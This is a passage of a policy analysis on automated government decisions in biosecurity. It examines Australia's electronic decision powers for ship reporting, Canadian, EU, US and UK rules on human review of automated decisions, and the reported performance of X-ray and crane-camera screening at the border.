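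It is also unclear how soon a person would check an error. The Director undertakes to have discrepancies investigated "immediately", but describes the audits that flag them as quarterly. The delay may be short if the error stops processing, but if it surfaces only in a quarterly audit, the ship could have unloaded and left weeks earlier.

The Director gives a different example of failure, in which a telecommunications outage prevents a ship from reporting that people on board are ill. Without an update, the program decides not to ask for anything. An officer may then substitute a decision to ask. This works legally, and the officer could also use sections 200 and 201 directly. But the officer would have to learn of the illness some other way, because the outage would also have cut off the officer's usual source.

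### Routine but discretionary

The Director of Biosecurity's *Explanatory Statement* (2023) was the first to set out the official case for automating these decisions. It describes them as "routine decisions that are less complex in nature", in which particular facts are "reliably established". According to the statement, they do not involve "highly subjective elements", and a program can make them without "evaluative judgement". It also calls them "discretionary in nature" and acknowledges that the provisions require a state of mind.

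These descriptions conflict less than they appear to. The Act requires an officer to suspect only that a person has certain information or documents. A ship's operator almost always knows where the ship has been and who on board is sick, so an officer who considered the matter would nearly always form that suspicion, and little is lost when a program skips this step.

Officers' discretion comes mainly from the word "may". An officer can decide not to ask for more information, or can ask a ship from a low-risk port because something about it seems wrong. The program replaces this choice with a rule set in advance. That is probably an improvement for a seasonal questionnaire, because every ship that meets the criteria gets the same questions, whichever officer is on duty, and filling in a form burdens a clean ship far less than having its cargo held. Officers can also still ask for information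 themselves, so the program would reduce the amount of judgement in the system only if they came to treat the absence of a questionnaire as a sign that a ship was safe.

The claim that no evaluation is involved is weaker. Deciding which countries belong on the risk list, when the season starts and which vessels the rule covers takes scientific judgement, and those judgements can become out of date if the pest spreads to a new country. In the replacement statement, the Director of Biosecurity adds that the program's rules include "formulas that weigh different factors". Weighing factors means evaluating them, even if this happened when the rules were written and not when the ship arrived. It is more accurate to say that the program applies judgements experts have already made. Automating that is reasonable, but it makes reviewing the rules at least as important as reviewing individual decisions.

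The reasoning does not extend easily to the rest of the eligible list. Section 136 belongs to a group of provisions for managing an unacceptable level of biosecurity risk, and whether a risk is unacceptable is much harder to decide than whether an operator has a logbook. Section 541A does not mention complexity, but according to the explanatory statements, the Director intends people to make all complex decisions, including those that involve weighing evidence, applying expert knowledge to a changing situation or obtaining the Director's written approval.

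### What the Senate committee obtained

The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation, which examines the rules that ministers and officials make under Acts of Parliament, prompted the replacement statement. On 7 February 2024, it raised concerns about the determination, which had been registered less than two months earlier. The agriculture minister replied on 21 March, and a week later the committee asked for more in its *Delegated Legislation Monitor 4 of 2024* (2024).

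The committee objects because, under administrative law, when Parliament gives an official a discretion, the official must consider the merits of each case. A program that applies fixed criteria may prevent this, or "fetter" the discretion. The committee therefore accepts technology that assists a decision-maker but opposes fully automating discretionary decisions. It makes an exception where the discretion is narrow and the decision-maker has to apply objective criteria.

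The stink bug questionnaire fits the exception fairly well, but another instrument the committee examined that year is a poor fit. A visa condition for foreign students requires the immigration minister to be satisfied that a student's research does not create an unreasonable risk of an unwanted transfer of critical technology. The instrument appeared to let a program make that assessment, and its explanatory statement did little more than restate this.

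The committee wanted to know how the safeguards for the biosecurity determination worked. The minister had told it that officers could override the program "at any point in time" and that an audit trail could help them find errors. The committee replied that it still did not know how anyone would identify an error, when the department would generate an audit trail, or what would cause an officer to intervene. It also asked the minister to publish his explanations in the explanatory statement, where the people affected could read them.

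The replacement, registered on 13 June 2024, contains most of this. It adds the ship examples, a description of the department's reviews and audits, a list of matters an officer may consider before substituting a decision, and a reason for the lack of independent review. It states that the department designed the program with industry over five years and took account of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions. It also removes a reference to a nonexistent subsection 5(4).

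The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) calls the amended statement an example of "a best-practice approach" to explaining automated decisions and the safeguards around them. The praise applies only to the explanation, as the committee does not assess policy merits and did not test the program. The committee's work changed what the public could learn about the program, but the legal text of the determination and the program's powers stayed the same.

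The committee may have trouble repeating the exercise for other programs. It raised automated decision-making twice in 2024 and not at all in 2023. It acknowledges that it may not be clear from an instrument that a program is involved, so it depends on departments to tell it.

### Correcting and challenging an electronic decision

The department keeps an audit trail of every electronic decision and of every case in which an officer replaces one. According to the Director of Biosecurity, it also keeps earlier versions of the program's rules. If a ship's operator disputes a demand from last January, an investigator needs the risk list that applied then, because the current one may give a different result.

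Staff routinely review decisions to confirm that they follow the law and the program's rules, and also check that users have entered true information. If a review finds an incorrect decision, an officer can substitute another, and the Director or a delegate can change the rule to prevent the error from recurring. These procedures are sensible, but neither explanatory statement gives the number of decisions the program makes, the size of the audit samples or the number of errors found. For the seasonal questionnaire, the most useful figure would be what share of the ships that should have received it actually did. An audit could estimate this by sampling ships that the program did not send it to and checking their voyages against independent records.

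People affected by a decision can also raise concerns through a dedicated feedback mechanism, and an officer can then review the case. The officer may consider matters such as the accuracy of the information, the urgency of the decision, and whether the information or document exists. Its existence is important when the program has ordered a master to produce test results that nobody on board has. Unless an officer withdrew the demand, the master would face a penalty for failing to do something impossible, although a court might well decline to impose it.

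Operators who receive an unnecessary questionnaire have a reason to complain, so their feedback can help the department reduce false alarms. The department has to find missed ships itself, because an operator who should have received a questionnaire but did not has no reason to complain and may not know that anything went wrong. The farmers whom the pest would harm know even less.

Australian law offers two main kinds of review outside the program. In merits review, a new decision-maker reconsiders the case and can reach a different result. In judicial review, a court decides whether the decision was lawful. The Department of Agriculture's *Reviewable decisions* explains that merits review is available for the decisions listed in section 574 of the Act. A person has 30 days from receiving written notice to apply for an internal review, in which a new decision-maker can affirm, vary or replace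 the decision. Anyone still dissatisfied can go to the independent Administrative Review Tribunal.

Some decisions that the Director makes personally can go straight to the tribunal. This is why, under section 541A(6), an electronic decision does not count as one the Director made personally. If a reviewable decision were automated, the affected person would normally start with an internal review and so get a fresh decision from the department before needing the tribunal. Internal review would be a stronger check than substitution because the reviewer would have to consider the merits, whereas an officer may substitute a decision but has no duty to look for decisions that need replacing.

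The four automated powers are not on the section 574 list, so decisions made under them are not currently open to merits review. The minister declined to change this, arguing that a demand for information is only a preliminary step and does not "in and of itself" affect anybody's rights and obligations. A 1999 guide from the Administrative Review Council, a government advisory body, recognises preliminary decisions as a possible exception to merits review, and the committee accepted the minister's argument.

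This argument is only half convincing. A demand for information does come before the decisions that really matter to a ship, and a full review of every questionnaire could take longer than the voyage. But a person who receives a demand under section 195(2) must answer it or risk up to two years in prison, so the program creates a legal obligation. The minister pointed out that automation does not extend to pursuing penalties for false or misleading information, and that only a court can impose a penalty or convict anyone. This protects people from automatic punishment, but it comes late for someone who only wants to establish that the program should not have issued the demand.

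Judicial review remains available, but it is better suited to a claim that the Director had no power to automate a decision than to a claim that the decision was unwise. Subsection (4) also narrows review, because an applicant cannot win by showing that nobody formed the suspicion the Act would have required of an officer.

### Robodebt and the wider reforms

The Senate committee asked the minister about these safeguards partly because of Robodebt, a government scheme that used automated calculations to claim back supposed welfare overpayments from hundreds of thousands of people, often unlawfully. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to the law firm JWS (2025), the commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. Under this framework, people would have a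 clear path to review, departments' websites would explain the automated services in plain language, and business rules and algorithms would be published so that independent experts could examine them. The commission also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical soundness, fairness, bias and ease of use.

The ship program partly meets these recommendations. Operators can give feedback and go to court, but they cannot seek merits review. The replacement statement explains the program clearly enough, but it is in a register of legislation, where a shipping agent is unlikely to look for help. It illustrates the business rules with examples but does not set them out in full. Some secrecy is arguably justified, because an operator who knew every criterion could word a report to avoid the questionnaire. This reason is weak for the stink bug rule, because the Department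 of Agriculture publicises its seasonal measures against the pest.

The largest gap is that no independent body has the specific task of checking the department's conclusions. The department writes the program's rules, runs the program, verifies the data and reviews the results. Its officers probably understand the risks better than any outside auditor, but they also have an interest in the program's success. An outside auditor could, for instance, ask for the share of missed ships and publish it.

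The minister told the Senate committee in March 2024 that the government had committed to consider legislative reform in response to the commission. Officials from the Attorney-General's Department and the Ombudsman's office briefed the committee that June on their progress towards a consistent approach across the federal government. The department had opened a consultation by early 2025. LSJ's *The latest developments in law reform advocacy February 2025* (2025) reports that three committees of lawyers had contributed to a letter informing the Law Council's submission.

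The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024 proposed a narrower privacy reform, according to HWL Ebsworth's *Privacy reforms*, a law firm's commentary. Businesses and agencies would face new transparency requirements when a computer program made a decision, or substantially and directly helped staff to make one. The requirements would apply only if the program used personal information about an individual and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect an individual's rights or interests. Covering assistance as well as full automation is useful, because an officer who approves whatever a program recommends may add little to the decision. But the stink bug questionnaire depends on facts about a ship, so the requirements probably wouldn't apply to it. The health questionnaire is more likely to be covered because the program acts on crew members' symptoms, although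 the resulting demand goes to the ship's operator or agent.

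## General AI and data laws: how much human review they require

Many general laws on AI and data, like Australia's proposed privacy requirements, do not fit plant health well because they are better suited to decisions about loans, welfare claims and job applications. They also differ in when they require a person to review an automated decision. In Canada, this depends on a score for the system's likely impact. The European Union's AI Act uses a list of high-risk uses, and European data protection law applies when a decision significantly affects an individual.

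An imaginary case can test all of these laws. A nursery applies for a permit to import young cherry trees. A program rates the risk of a bacterial disease as too high and refuses the permit. Nobody at the authority reads the application, and the nursery loses a planting season.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Canadian government has had a rule on automated decisions since 2019, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers any technology that federal institutions use to make, or help make, an administrative decision, which is a decision by an authorised official that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

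The refusal of the nursery's permit application qualifies because the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the assessment of permit applications as an example. The guide also counts businesses as clients, so the nursery can be a company or one person. The software does not have to use AI. A program that follows fixed rules can count, and so can one that only gives an officer a score.

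The directive exempts programs that apply straightforward criteria set by law. If a regulation banned cherry trees from the country of origin, the directive would not cover a program that enforced the ban. The directive applies in the imaginary case because the program rates a risk that an officer would otherwise have to judge. The exemption is sensible because a reviewer has little to decide when the regulation already determines the outcome, but it removes a chance to notice that someone entered the wrong country.

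Before a system goes into use, the department completes the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures that reduce the risk. A department that earns at least 80 percent of those points (62 or more) may deduct 15 percent from its risk score.

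The impact level depends on the result as a percentage of the maximum. Level I (little or no impact) covers results up to 25 percent, Level II (moderate) up to 50 percent, Level III (high) up to 75 percent, and Level IV (very high) anything above that. The department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and it must publish the final version.

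The instruction that a department must select the lowest-scoring option when it does not know the answer to a question is hard to defend. This is suitably strict for the mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it is lenient for the risk questions. A department that has never studied whether a mistaken permit could let in a pest that persists may score lower than one that has found that it could.

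### What each level requires of people

Under the directive's 2023 text, a program at Level I or II may decide without direct human involvement. At Level III or IV, the process must include specific points where people intervene, and a human must make the final decision.

Other duties increase with the level. Level I has no training requirement, and peer review starts at Level II, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. At that level, at least one qualified expert reviews the system, and the department must have documentation on its design and functions. Level III adds compulsory training and approval by the deputy head, the official in charge of the department. At Level IV, at least two experts review the system, staff repeat their training, and the Treasury Board must approve the system.

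The 2023 text does not specify what the human should do. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed that at the lower two levels, people would take part in quality assurance and could override the program. At the upper two, they would review its decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness before making the final decision. Departments would also record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and use the records to find and correct problems.

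If a record of overrides showed that plant health officers kept reversing the program's refusals of trees from one country, the authority would have reason to check how the program rated that country. An empty record would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the program was right or that officers had stopped checking its decisions.

The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that amendments made on 24 June 2025 improved senior-level accountability, testing and monitoring. The assessment tool's instructions, updated in May 2026, still link the extent of human involvement to the impact level.

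### Scoring the refused permit

The refusal looks like Level II under the directive's descriptions. The harm is mainly economic, and the nursery can apply again, so the effects are moderate, likely reversible and short-term. If the refusal put the nursery out of business, Level III would fit better because it covers ongoing effects that can be difficult to reverse.

However, the department has to assess the whole system, which presumably grants permits as well as refusing them. A permit granted by mistake could let in a disease that nobody can eradicate. The directive associates irreversible and perpetual effects with Level IV, and the assessment covers the sustainability of an ecosystem, among other interests. A plant health authority that considered only refusals would therefore underestimate the system's impact.

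The points may put a program at a different level than the descriptions do. In an invented example, the department gives the program 10 points for the project, 8 for the system, 6 for the algorithm, 5 for the decision, 26 for impact and 15 for data. The total is 70, or 41 percent of the maximum, which makes the program Level II and allows it to refuse the permit on its own.

Now suppose the department replaces the program with a machine-learning model trained on a large and sensitive dataset. The impact and decision scores stay the same, but the project gets 14 points, the system 12, the algorithm 13 and the data 28. The total is 98 points, or 58 percent, which is Level III, so an officer has to make the final decision. But if the department earns at least 62 mitigation points, it can deduct 15 percent from the total, which leaves about 83 points, or 49 percent. That brings the score back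 to Level II, where an officer no longer has to make the final decision.

Good safeguards can thus remove the requirement for a human decision, even though they may not catch the same errors as the officer. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, and a department could do well on all of these without having staff who know much about cherry diseases.

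The weights also make it impossible to reach Level III on impact alone. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision, and nothing else, would have 60 points, or 36 percent. Every real system will score some points in the other areas, but a permit program may use little personal or classified information, which should keep its data score low. A program that could admit a pest that does irreversible harm may therefore be placed at a lower level than one that handles sensitive files about people. This is the biggest weakness of the Canadian method for plant health, and an authority would do well to require an officer's decision for some permits even when the score doesn't require one.

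Low scores do occur. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage employment insurance work gives it 30 points, which put it at Level I, under an older version of the questionnaire.

### An assessment at the Canadian Food Inspection Agency

The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) has completed at least one assessment, for a model that sorts food establishments in Canada into seven risk categories. CFIA's *Audit of Establishment-based Risk Assessment Model* (2025) puts the model at Level II. It is unclear whether the agency has published the assessment, as the directive requires; the auditors mention only that it was done. They did not examine plant imports or the separate model for importers, which CFIA also developed to help prioritise inspections.

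The auditors found that the food model only partly complied with the directive. It had gone through peer review and a privacy assessment, and businesses could raise concerns about their results. But nobody had carried out the required risk assessment, gender-based analysis or formal bias test during its development. The agency planned to reach full compliance by 30 September 2026.

Because the agency's databases lacked common fields, the model missed 76 percent of the complaint files from April to December 2024 and 77.5 percent of the recall files from a longer period. A task force later added identifiers to five years of recall files by hand. When the auditors tested an imaginary dairy, adding a zero to its production volume moved it from category 5 to the riskier category 4, and dropping one moved it to category 6.

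Under official guidance, inspectors were supposed to check the information that businesses had supplied. In 58 sampled inspection results, the auditors found no record of such a check. Some inspectors may have checked without recording it, because the database had no specific field for this. Inspectors could not correct the information themselves.

A rule that a human must make the final decision would not have solved these problems. An officer who sees only that a dairy is in category 5 cannot tell that the model missed a complaint or that someone left out a zero. Nor could an officer find such errors in a risk rating for cherry trees without the pest records behind it. To review a decision usefully, an officer needs to see the inputs as well as the number of points or the level.

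Two systems at the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) are closer to import control. CBSA's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2025) for its Export Compliance Dashboard describes a tool that compares export declarations with past records and scores shipments for possible non-compliance. Officers use the score with other information to choose which shipments to examine, and CBSA has committed not to let the tool decide other regulatory actions against exporters. The agency's system for import duties is more automated. It uses fixed rules to calculate duties and taxes and report possible violations, but its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2025) states that people can intervene and override it in all scenarios.

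### The European Union's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as certain machinery, or because Annex III lists its use. The annex covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

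The annex's entries on border control concern people. They include lie detectors, systems for examining visa and asylum applications, and systems that assess the risk posed by someone entering the EU. They do not cover a scanner that looks for larvae in a crate of mangoes. The entry on critical infrastructure covers things like road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity, and the entry on public benefits covers people's eligibility for assistance. Neither applies to an import permit for a nursery.

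Most plant health screening therefore appears to fall outside the list, but some uses are less clear. Software that scored arriving passengers on how likely they were to be carrying prohibited fruit might be covered, because it would assess a risk posed by a person and the annex does not limit that entry to security, migration and health risks. A system that evaluated evidence in a criminal case about smuggled plants might come under law enforcement. Authorities would need legal advice on such cases, but neither resembles the refused permit.

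The Act may also not cover the permit program because of how the program works. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. If the program adds up fixed scores for origin, species and treatment, it may not count as AI, even though the effect on the nursery is the same. In Canada, it would still need an assessment.

Even for systems on the list, the main duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, the date the law firm Ropes & Gray used in its comparison of European and British rules. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

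### The abilities Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to do. A plant health authority could voluntarily adopt these requirements, which are more precise than a general demand for human review.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, and to monitor it for faults and unexpected results. In the permit program, for example, an officer would need to know that the model was trained on very few applications from the country where the cherry trees grew. Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, but awareness does not necessarily prevent it, so this requirement is probably the least dependable part of the article.

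Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. A risk rating of 0.8 could mean an 80 percent chance that the trees are infected, or only that the application ranks as riskier than most others, and an officer who confuses the two could refuse many healthy trees. Overseers also need the power to disregard, override or reverse the output, or to decide not to use the system at all. They must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely, for instance if someone discovers that the pest list is out of date.

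The company that develops the system has to design it so that people can do these things, and the organisation that uses it has to assign the overseers. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* notes that these overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority is easy to neglect. For example, an officer who needs a manager's signature to depart from the program's advice, but not to follow it, has less power to disregard the output than the design suggests.

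Article 14 does not generally require a person to review every output. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. A checklist from the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), similarly recommends more formal and robust oversight for high-risk processing of personal data and accepts lighter arrangements for low-risk processing. A permit program could therefore refuse the nursery's application before its overseer had looked at it, even if the overseer was well trained and able to stop the program at any time. At Canada's Level III, this arrangement would break the rule that a human makes the final decision.

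### High-impact AI in the United States

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget's Memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide suitable human oversight and a way for affected people to seek review.

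The words "principal basis" can cover a system even if an officer signs the refusal, so an agency cannot avoid the duties just by putting a person at the end of the process. But the memorandum, like the AI Act, does not cover software whose behaviour depends only on rules written by people, so an agency that automates permits with fixed rules may have no duties to the nursery under it.

If the permit program does use AI, it is debatable whether that use counts as high-impact. A refusal is legally binding, but an agency could argue that losing a shipment of cherry trees affects neither rights nor safety in the sense the memorandum intends. The agency makes the initial judgement itself. The memorandum also requires agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses, so the Department of Agriculture has to disclose which of its systems it considers high-impact. An importer could start with that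 inventory, although it would not show whether an officer read a particular application.

### Decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This covers decisions made by simple rules as well as by AI. If the nursery belongs to a sole trader (one person trading without a company), Article 22 probably covers the refusal, because the application contains personal data, the refusal has a legal effect and nobody took part in the decision.

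The ban does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that rest on the person's explicit consent, or that EU or national law authorises. A government would normally rely on legal authorisation. For contracts and consent, Article 22 itself guarantees the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, so the nursery owner's rights would depend on how the legislature wrote it.

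The scope of Article 22 therefore depends largely on the word "solely". In *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, the Dutch data protection authority treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks meaningful human intervention. If an officer approves every refusal without reading it, those decisions remain within Article 22. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority's final guidance of July 2025 requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those beyond the algorithm's inputs. For the cherry trees, these might include a recent laboratory test that the application form had no field for.

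The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the article's reach in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because SCHUFA could have denied making a decision and the lender might not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

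The reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment could apply to a plant health authority that buys risk scores from a contractor. If its officers almost always refused a permit when the score was high, the scoring might count as the decision, even if an officer signed the letter. The comparison is not exact, since the case concerned a private contract, but it suggests that an authority should look at how often its officers depart from the score. The American "principal basis" test leads to much the same result here.

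### The British test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and relaxed Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Organisations may make such decisions more freely, though limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention.

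The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Human involvement takes place while the organisation is making the decision and helps determine whether the rules on automated decisions apply. Human intervention comes afterwards, when a person asks for a review. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* says this must be a real review that could lead to a different result. Meaningful involvement is close to what plant health officials call human validation, provided the officer considers the application properly.

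The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the ICO published updated draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The ICO gives a recruitment example of meaningful involvement, in which a recruiter reviews each candidate's score and profile, can consult other material such as CVs, and then decides whether the candidate progresses. The recruiter must do this for every candidate, not just those with the highest scores.

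Ropes & Gray describe a less careful version, in which a tool screens 500 CVs overnight and a manager glances at its list of ten and invites them all. It is debatable whether the manager decided anything about those ten, and nobody looked at the other 490. A permit office could make the same mistake by asking officers to confirm only the approvals. They might catch a tree that shouldn't be admitted, but a decision to refuse a nursery's application would still be solely automated. Checking only the refusals would protect applicants but leave growers exposed to a mistaken permit. Data protection law gives the growers no remedy, because the decision isn't about them.

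*Humans in the lead* (LOTI and Shoosmiths, 2026) explains that in Britain, human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and is also a duty once the rules apply. This gives an authority an incentive to add enough human involvement to stay outside the rules. That is harmless if the officer really considers the case, but the authority may be tempted to overestimate how much its officers do. LOTI and Shoosmiths call for review that is timely, meaningful and competent. Timeliness is particularly important for live plants, since a correct decision is of little use to a grower if it comes months after planting time.

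### Why an importing company may have no data rights

If the nursery is a limited company, it cannot use Article 22 to demand that somebody review the refusal, even though the program, the trees and the loss are the same. The GDPR protects only natural persons, meaning human beings, and information about the company's previous shipments is not normally personal data. The British rules have the same limit.

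The application will probably name a director or employee, and that name is personal data. The person therefore has some rights over how the authority uses it, such as a right to correct it, but the decision is still about the company's trees rather than the person. A director who owned the whole business could argue that the refusal significantly affected her as an individual. That argument would probably fail in an ordinary case, though it would be stronger if the program had used her personal record of past violations.

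This distinction between individuals and companies makes little sense for plant health. The bacterial disease is just as dangerous whether a sole trader or a company imports it, and a refusal may hurt a small company more than a wealthy individual. Since most large importers are companies, data protection law will cover only a minority of the trade by volume, which makes it a poor basis for a general duty of human review at the border.

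A company still has other protections. LOTI and Shoosmiths note that other public-sector frameworks often require human review and transparency for automated decisions outside Article 22. Depending on the country's administrative and plant health law, the company may have a right to reasons, an appeal or a court hearing. Canada's directive expressly covers businesses, and section 541A in Australia lets an officer replace an electronic decision whether it concerns a person or a company.

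### The same refusal under each rule

| Rule | Does it cover the refused permit? | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive, Level I or II | Yes, for a company or a sole trader, unless the program only applies straightforward legal criteria | No direct involvement in the decision |
| Canada's directive, Level III or IV | As for Level I or II | Intervene at specific points and make the final decision |
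| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Probably not, because Annex III does not list plant import permits | Nothing under the Act; for a listed use, a trained overseer must be able to override and stop the system |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Only if the program uses AI and the agency considers it high-impact | Provide suitable oversight and a way to seek review |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Probably for a sole trader, but normally not for a company | Take a meaningful part in the decision, unless an exception applies; the law behind an exception may require a later review |
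| UK data protection law | Probably for a sole trader, but normally not for a company | Review the refusal on request, with the power to change it |

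## Border screening: which items an officer sees

General laws on AI mostly concern what a person must do about a decision that software has made or proposed. In border screening, software also affects whether a person looks at an item at all. An officer can correct a false alarm by opening the parcel, but cannot find a prohibited plant in a parcel that never reaches the inspection bench.

Australia's experience is well documented, largely because of the Inspector-General of Biosecurity's *Efficacy and adequacy of department's X-ray scanning and detector dog screening techniques* (2022). The Inspector-General, an independent official who reviews the Director of Biosecurity's work, had access to the agriculture department's internal data. Those data are now several years old, but little published since could replace them.

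### A parcel from scanner to seizure

*Biosecurity Operations* (Willis, 2023), a presentation by the department's head of detection, describes a parcel from China labelled "Clothes". After a 3D X-ray scan, officers opened it and found 83 succulents hidden inside decorative cushions.

A detection algorithm can flag a parcel only if the parcel reaches a scanner. The department uses past detections to choose which groups of mail to screen. According to the Inspector-General of Biosecurity, the Sydney mail centre screened about 560,000 of the 2.7 million items in its parcel class between January 2018 and June 2020, or roughly one in five. The department has not routinely screened letters since 2012. Most mail therefore bypasses the department's scanners and dogs.

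A conventional 2D scanner on the conveyor belt produces a flat image coloured by density and thickness, with organic material in orange. A 3D scanner produces an image that an officer can rotate to help see objects that lie behind others. The detection algorithm, trained on a library of scanned fruit, meat, seafood and plants, analyses the 3D image. If part of the image resembles any of these items closely enough, the algorithm marks that part as an alert.

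An officer reads the image and decides whether to open the parcel. The officer can also open a parcel that has no alert if its image appears on the screen. Willis does not say whether the algorithm or an officer first noticed the succulents, so the case shows that 3D images are useful but is little evidence about the software.

Opening the parcel shows whether it contains anything suspicious, though a specialist may still have to identify the species. EPPO's *PM 3/96 (1) Official controls of passenger luggage at points of entry* (2024) sets out the next steps for luggage, and much the same logic applies to mail. Officials check any documents and whether the goods are prohibited or need a certificate. They confiscate goods that break the rules, give the passenger a notice of abandonment, and store the goods in a freezer or insect-proof bin until they are destroyed. They may skip the plant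 health inspection if the goods are prohibited or the documents are missing.

The scanner can produce an image and the algorithm can mark it without an officer, but neither can open or seize anything. Australia's 2023 determination on electronic decisions contains no power over goods, so a program cannot order anyone to destroy items such as succulents. But a parcel can pass without any action by an officer, because it continues along the belt unless someone stops it.

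Under one Australian plan for flights from New Zealand, an algorithm would analyse a scan of every bag, and bags it didn't flag would go through without anyone looking at the image. If it flagged a bag, an officer would check the image, and staff would mark the bag for inspection on arrival only if the officer confirmed the alert. A related proposal would use robots to pick flagged packets off a mail conveyor.

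By 2022, the department's computer systems automatically released air cargo when it entered Australian territory if it matched no risk profile and its documents had arrived beforehand. The Inspector-General found that officers had no legal authority to X-ray goods after their release, even if they had doubts about a package.

### A container photographed on the crane

The Biosecurity Automated Threat Detection System (BATDS) uses cameras on port cranes to find soil, plants and pests on the outside of shipping containers. The technology company Trellis Data developed it with the department and the port operator DP World. The fullest technical account is a set of slides titled *Biosecurity Automated Threat Detection System (BATDS)*, apparently made by the developer.

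As a crane unloads a container, the system uses data from the crane's controls to coordinate the camera movements. The cameras take an average of 457 images in 66 seconds with one pattern of movement, and 132 images in 24 seconds with a faster one. Software checks the images for biosecurity risk material, then classifies any it finds as soil, plant, pest or something else. It also reads the container's number so that staff can find the container later. A command centre displays the alert, and people inspect the flagged container on the ground.

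The system can do everything up to the alert without an officer. In the published accounts, people still inspect the container and deal with any contamination. The cameras photograph only the outside, so a container without an alert could still hold infested timber.

The Department of Agriculture tested the system at DP World's Brisbane terminal from June 2022. According to its *Upcoming Biosecurity Automated Threat Detection System (BATDS) Trial* (2022), officers were to inspect every container on the Country Action List, which covers higher-risk origins, and might choose others at random. They would then compare any contamination they found with the camera images. This is a good design because inspections did not depend on the alerts. If officers had inspected only flagged containers, they could have counted false alarms but not misses.

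The system performed poorly in the comparison, which covered 1,239 of the roughly 48,000 containers the cameras scanned. Officers made 119 detections, while the system had 15 "true positives", all of them soil. If those 15 are among the 119, as the example images suggest, the system found about 13 percent of what the officers found. According to the slides, the system missed detections because it lacked training data, and small objects are hard to see when the cameras must capture a whole container.

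The slides also state that an earlier proof of concept "detected threats 25x above expected levels". But they don't list any containers from that stage for which the system's results were compared with an officer's findings, so the extra detections could have been contamination that officers usually miss, or rust and paint. With a sensitivity of around 13 percent, the system could reasonably prompt officers to inspect extra containers, but the absence of a flag would be a bad reason to stop inspecting a container.

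### The department's claims for 3D scanners

The department has been much more positive about its 3D X-ray machines. The Department of Agriculture's *Innovative Biosecurity 3D X-ray Project* reports that the machines doubled detections at the airport and tripled them in the mail compared with existing methods. The department also claims that officers open a smaller share of bags and find prohibited material in a larger share of those they open.

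Some of the best evidence for 3D scanners comes from four simulated trials that the department ran with statisticians at the University of Melbourne in 2019 and 2020. In each trial, the same staff examined the same specially packed bags or parcels with 2D and 3D scanners. In the first, which used 40 bags, the odds of spotting prohibited material (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 2.11 times as high with 3D. At that ratio, an officer who found 70 percent of the items in 2D would find about 83 percent in 3D. The ratios in the second and third trials were 2.6 and 1.9.

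The results for harmless bags were less consistent. The odds of correctly identifying a bag with no risk item were almost three times as high with 3D as with 2D in the first trial, but only 1.1 times as high in the second. The fourth trial used 80 mail packages and only six staff. They found more than 98 percent of the risk packages with either scanner. They were better at choosing which packages to inspect with 3D and which to release with 2D, but the trial was too small to establish either difference.

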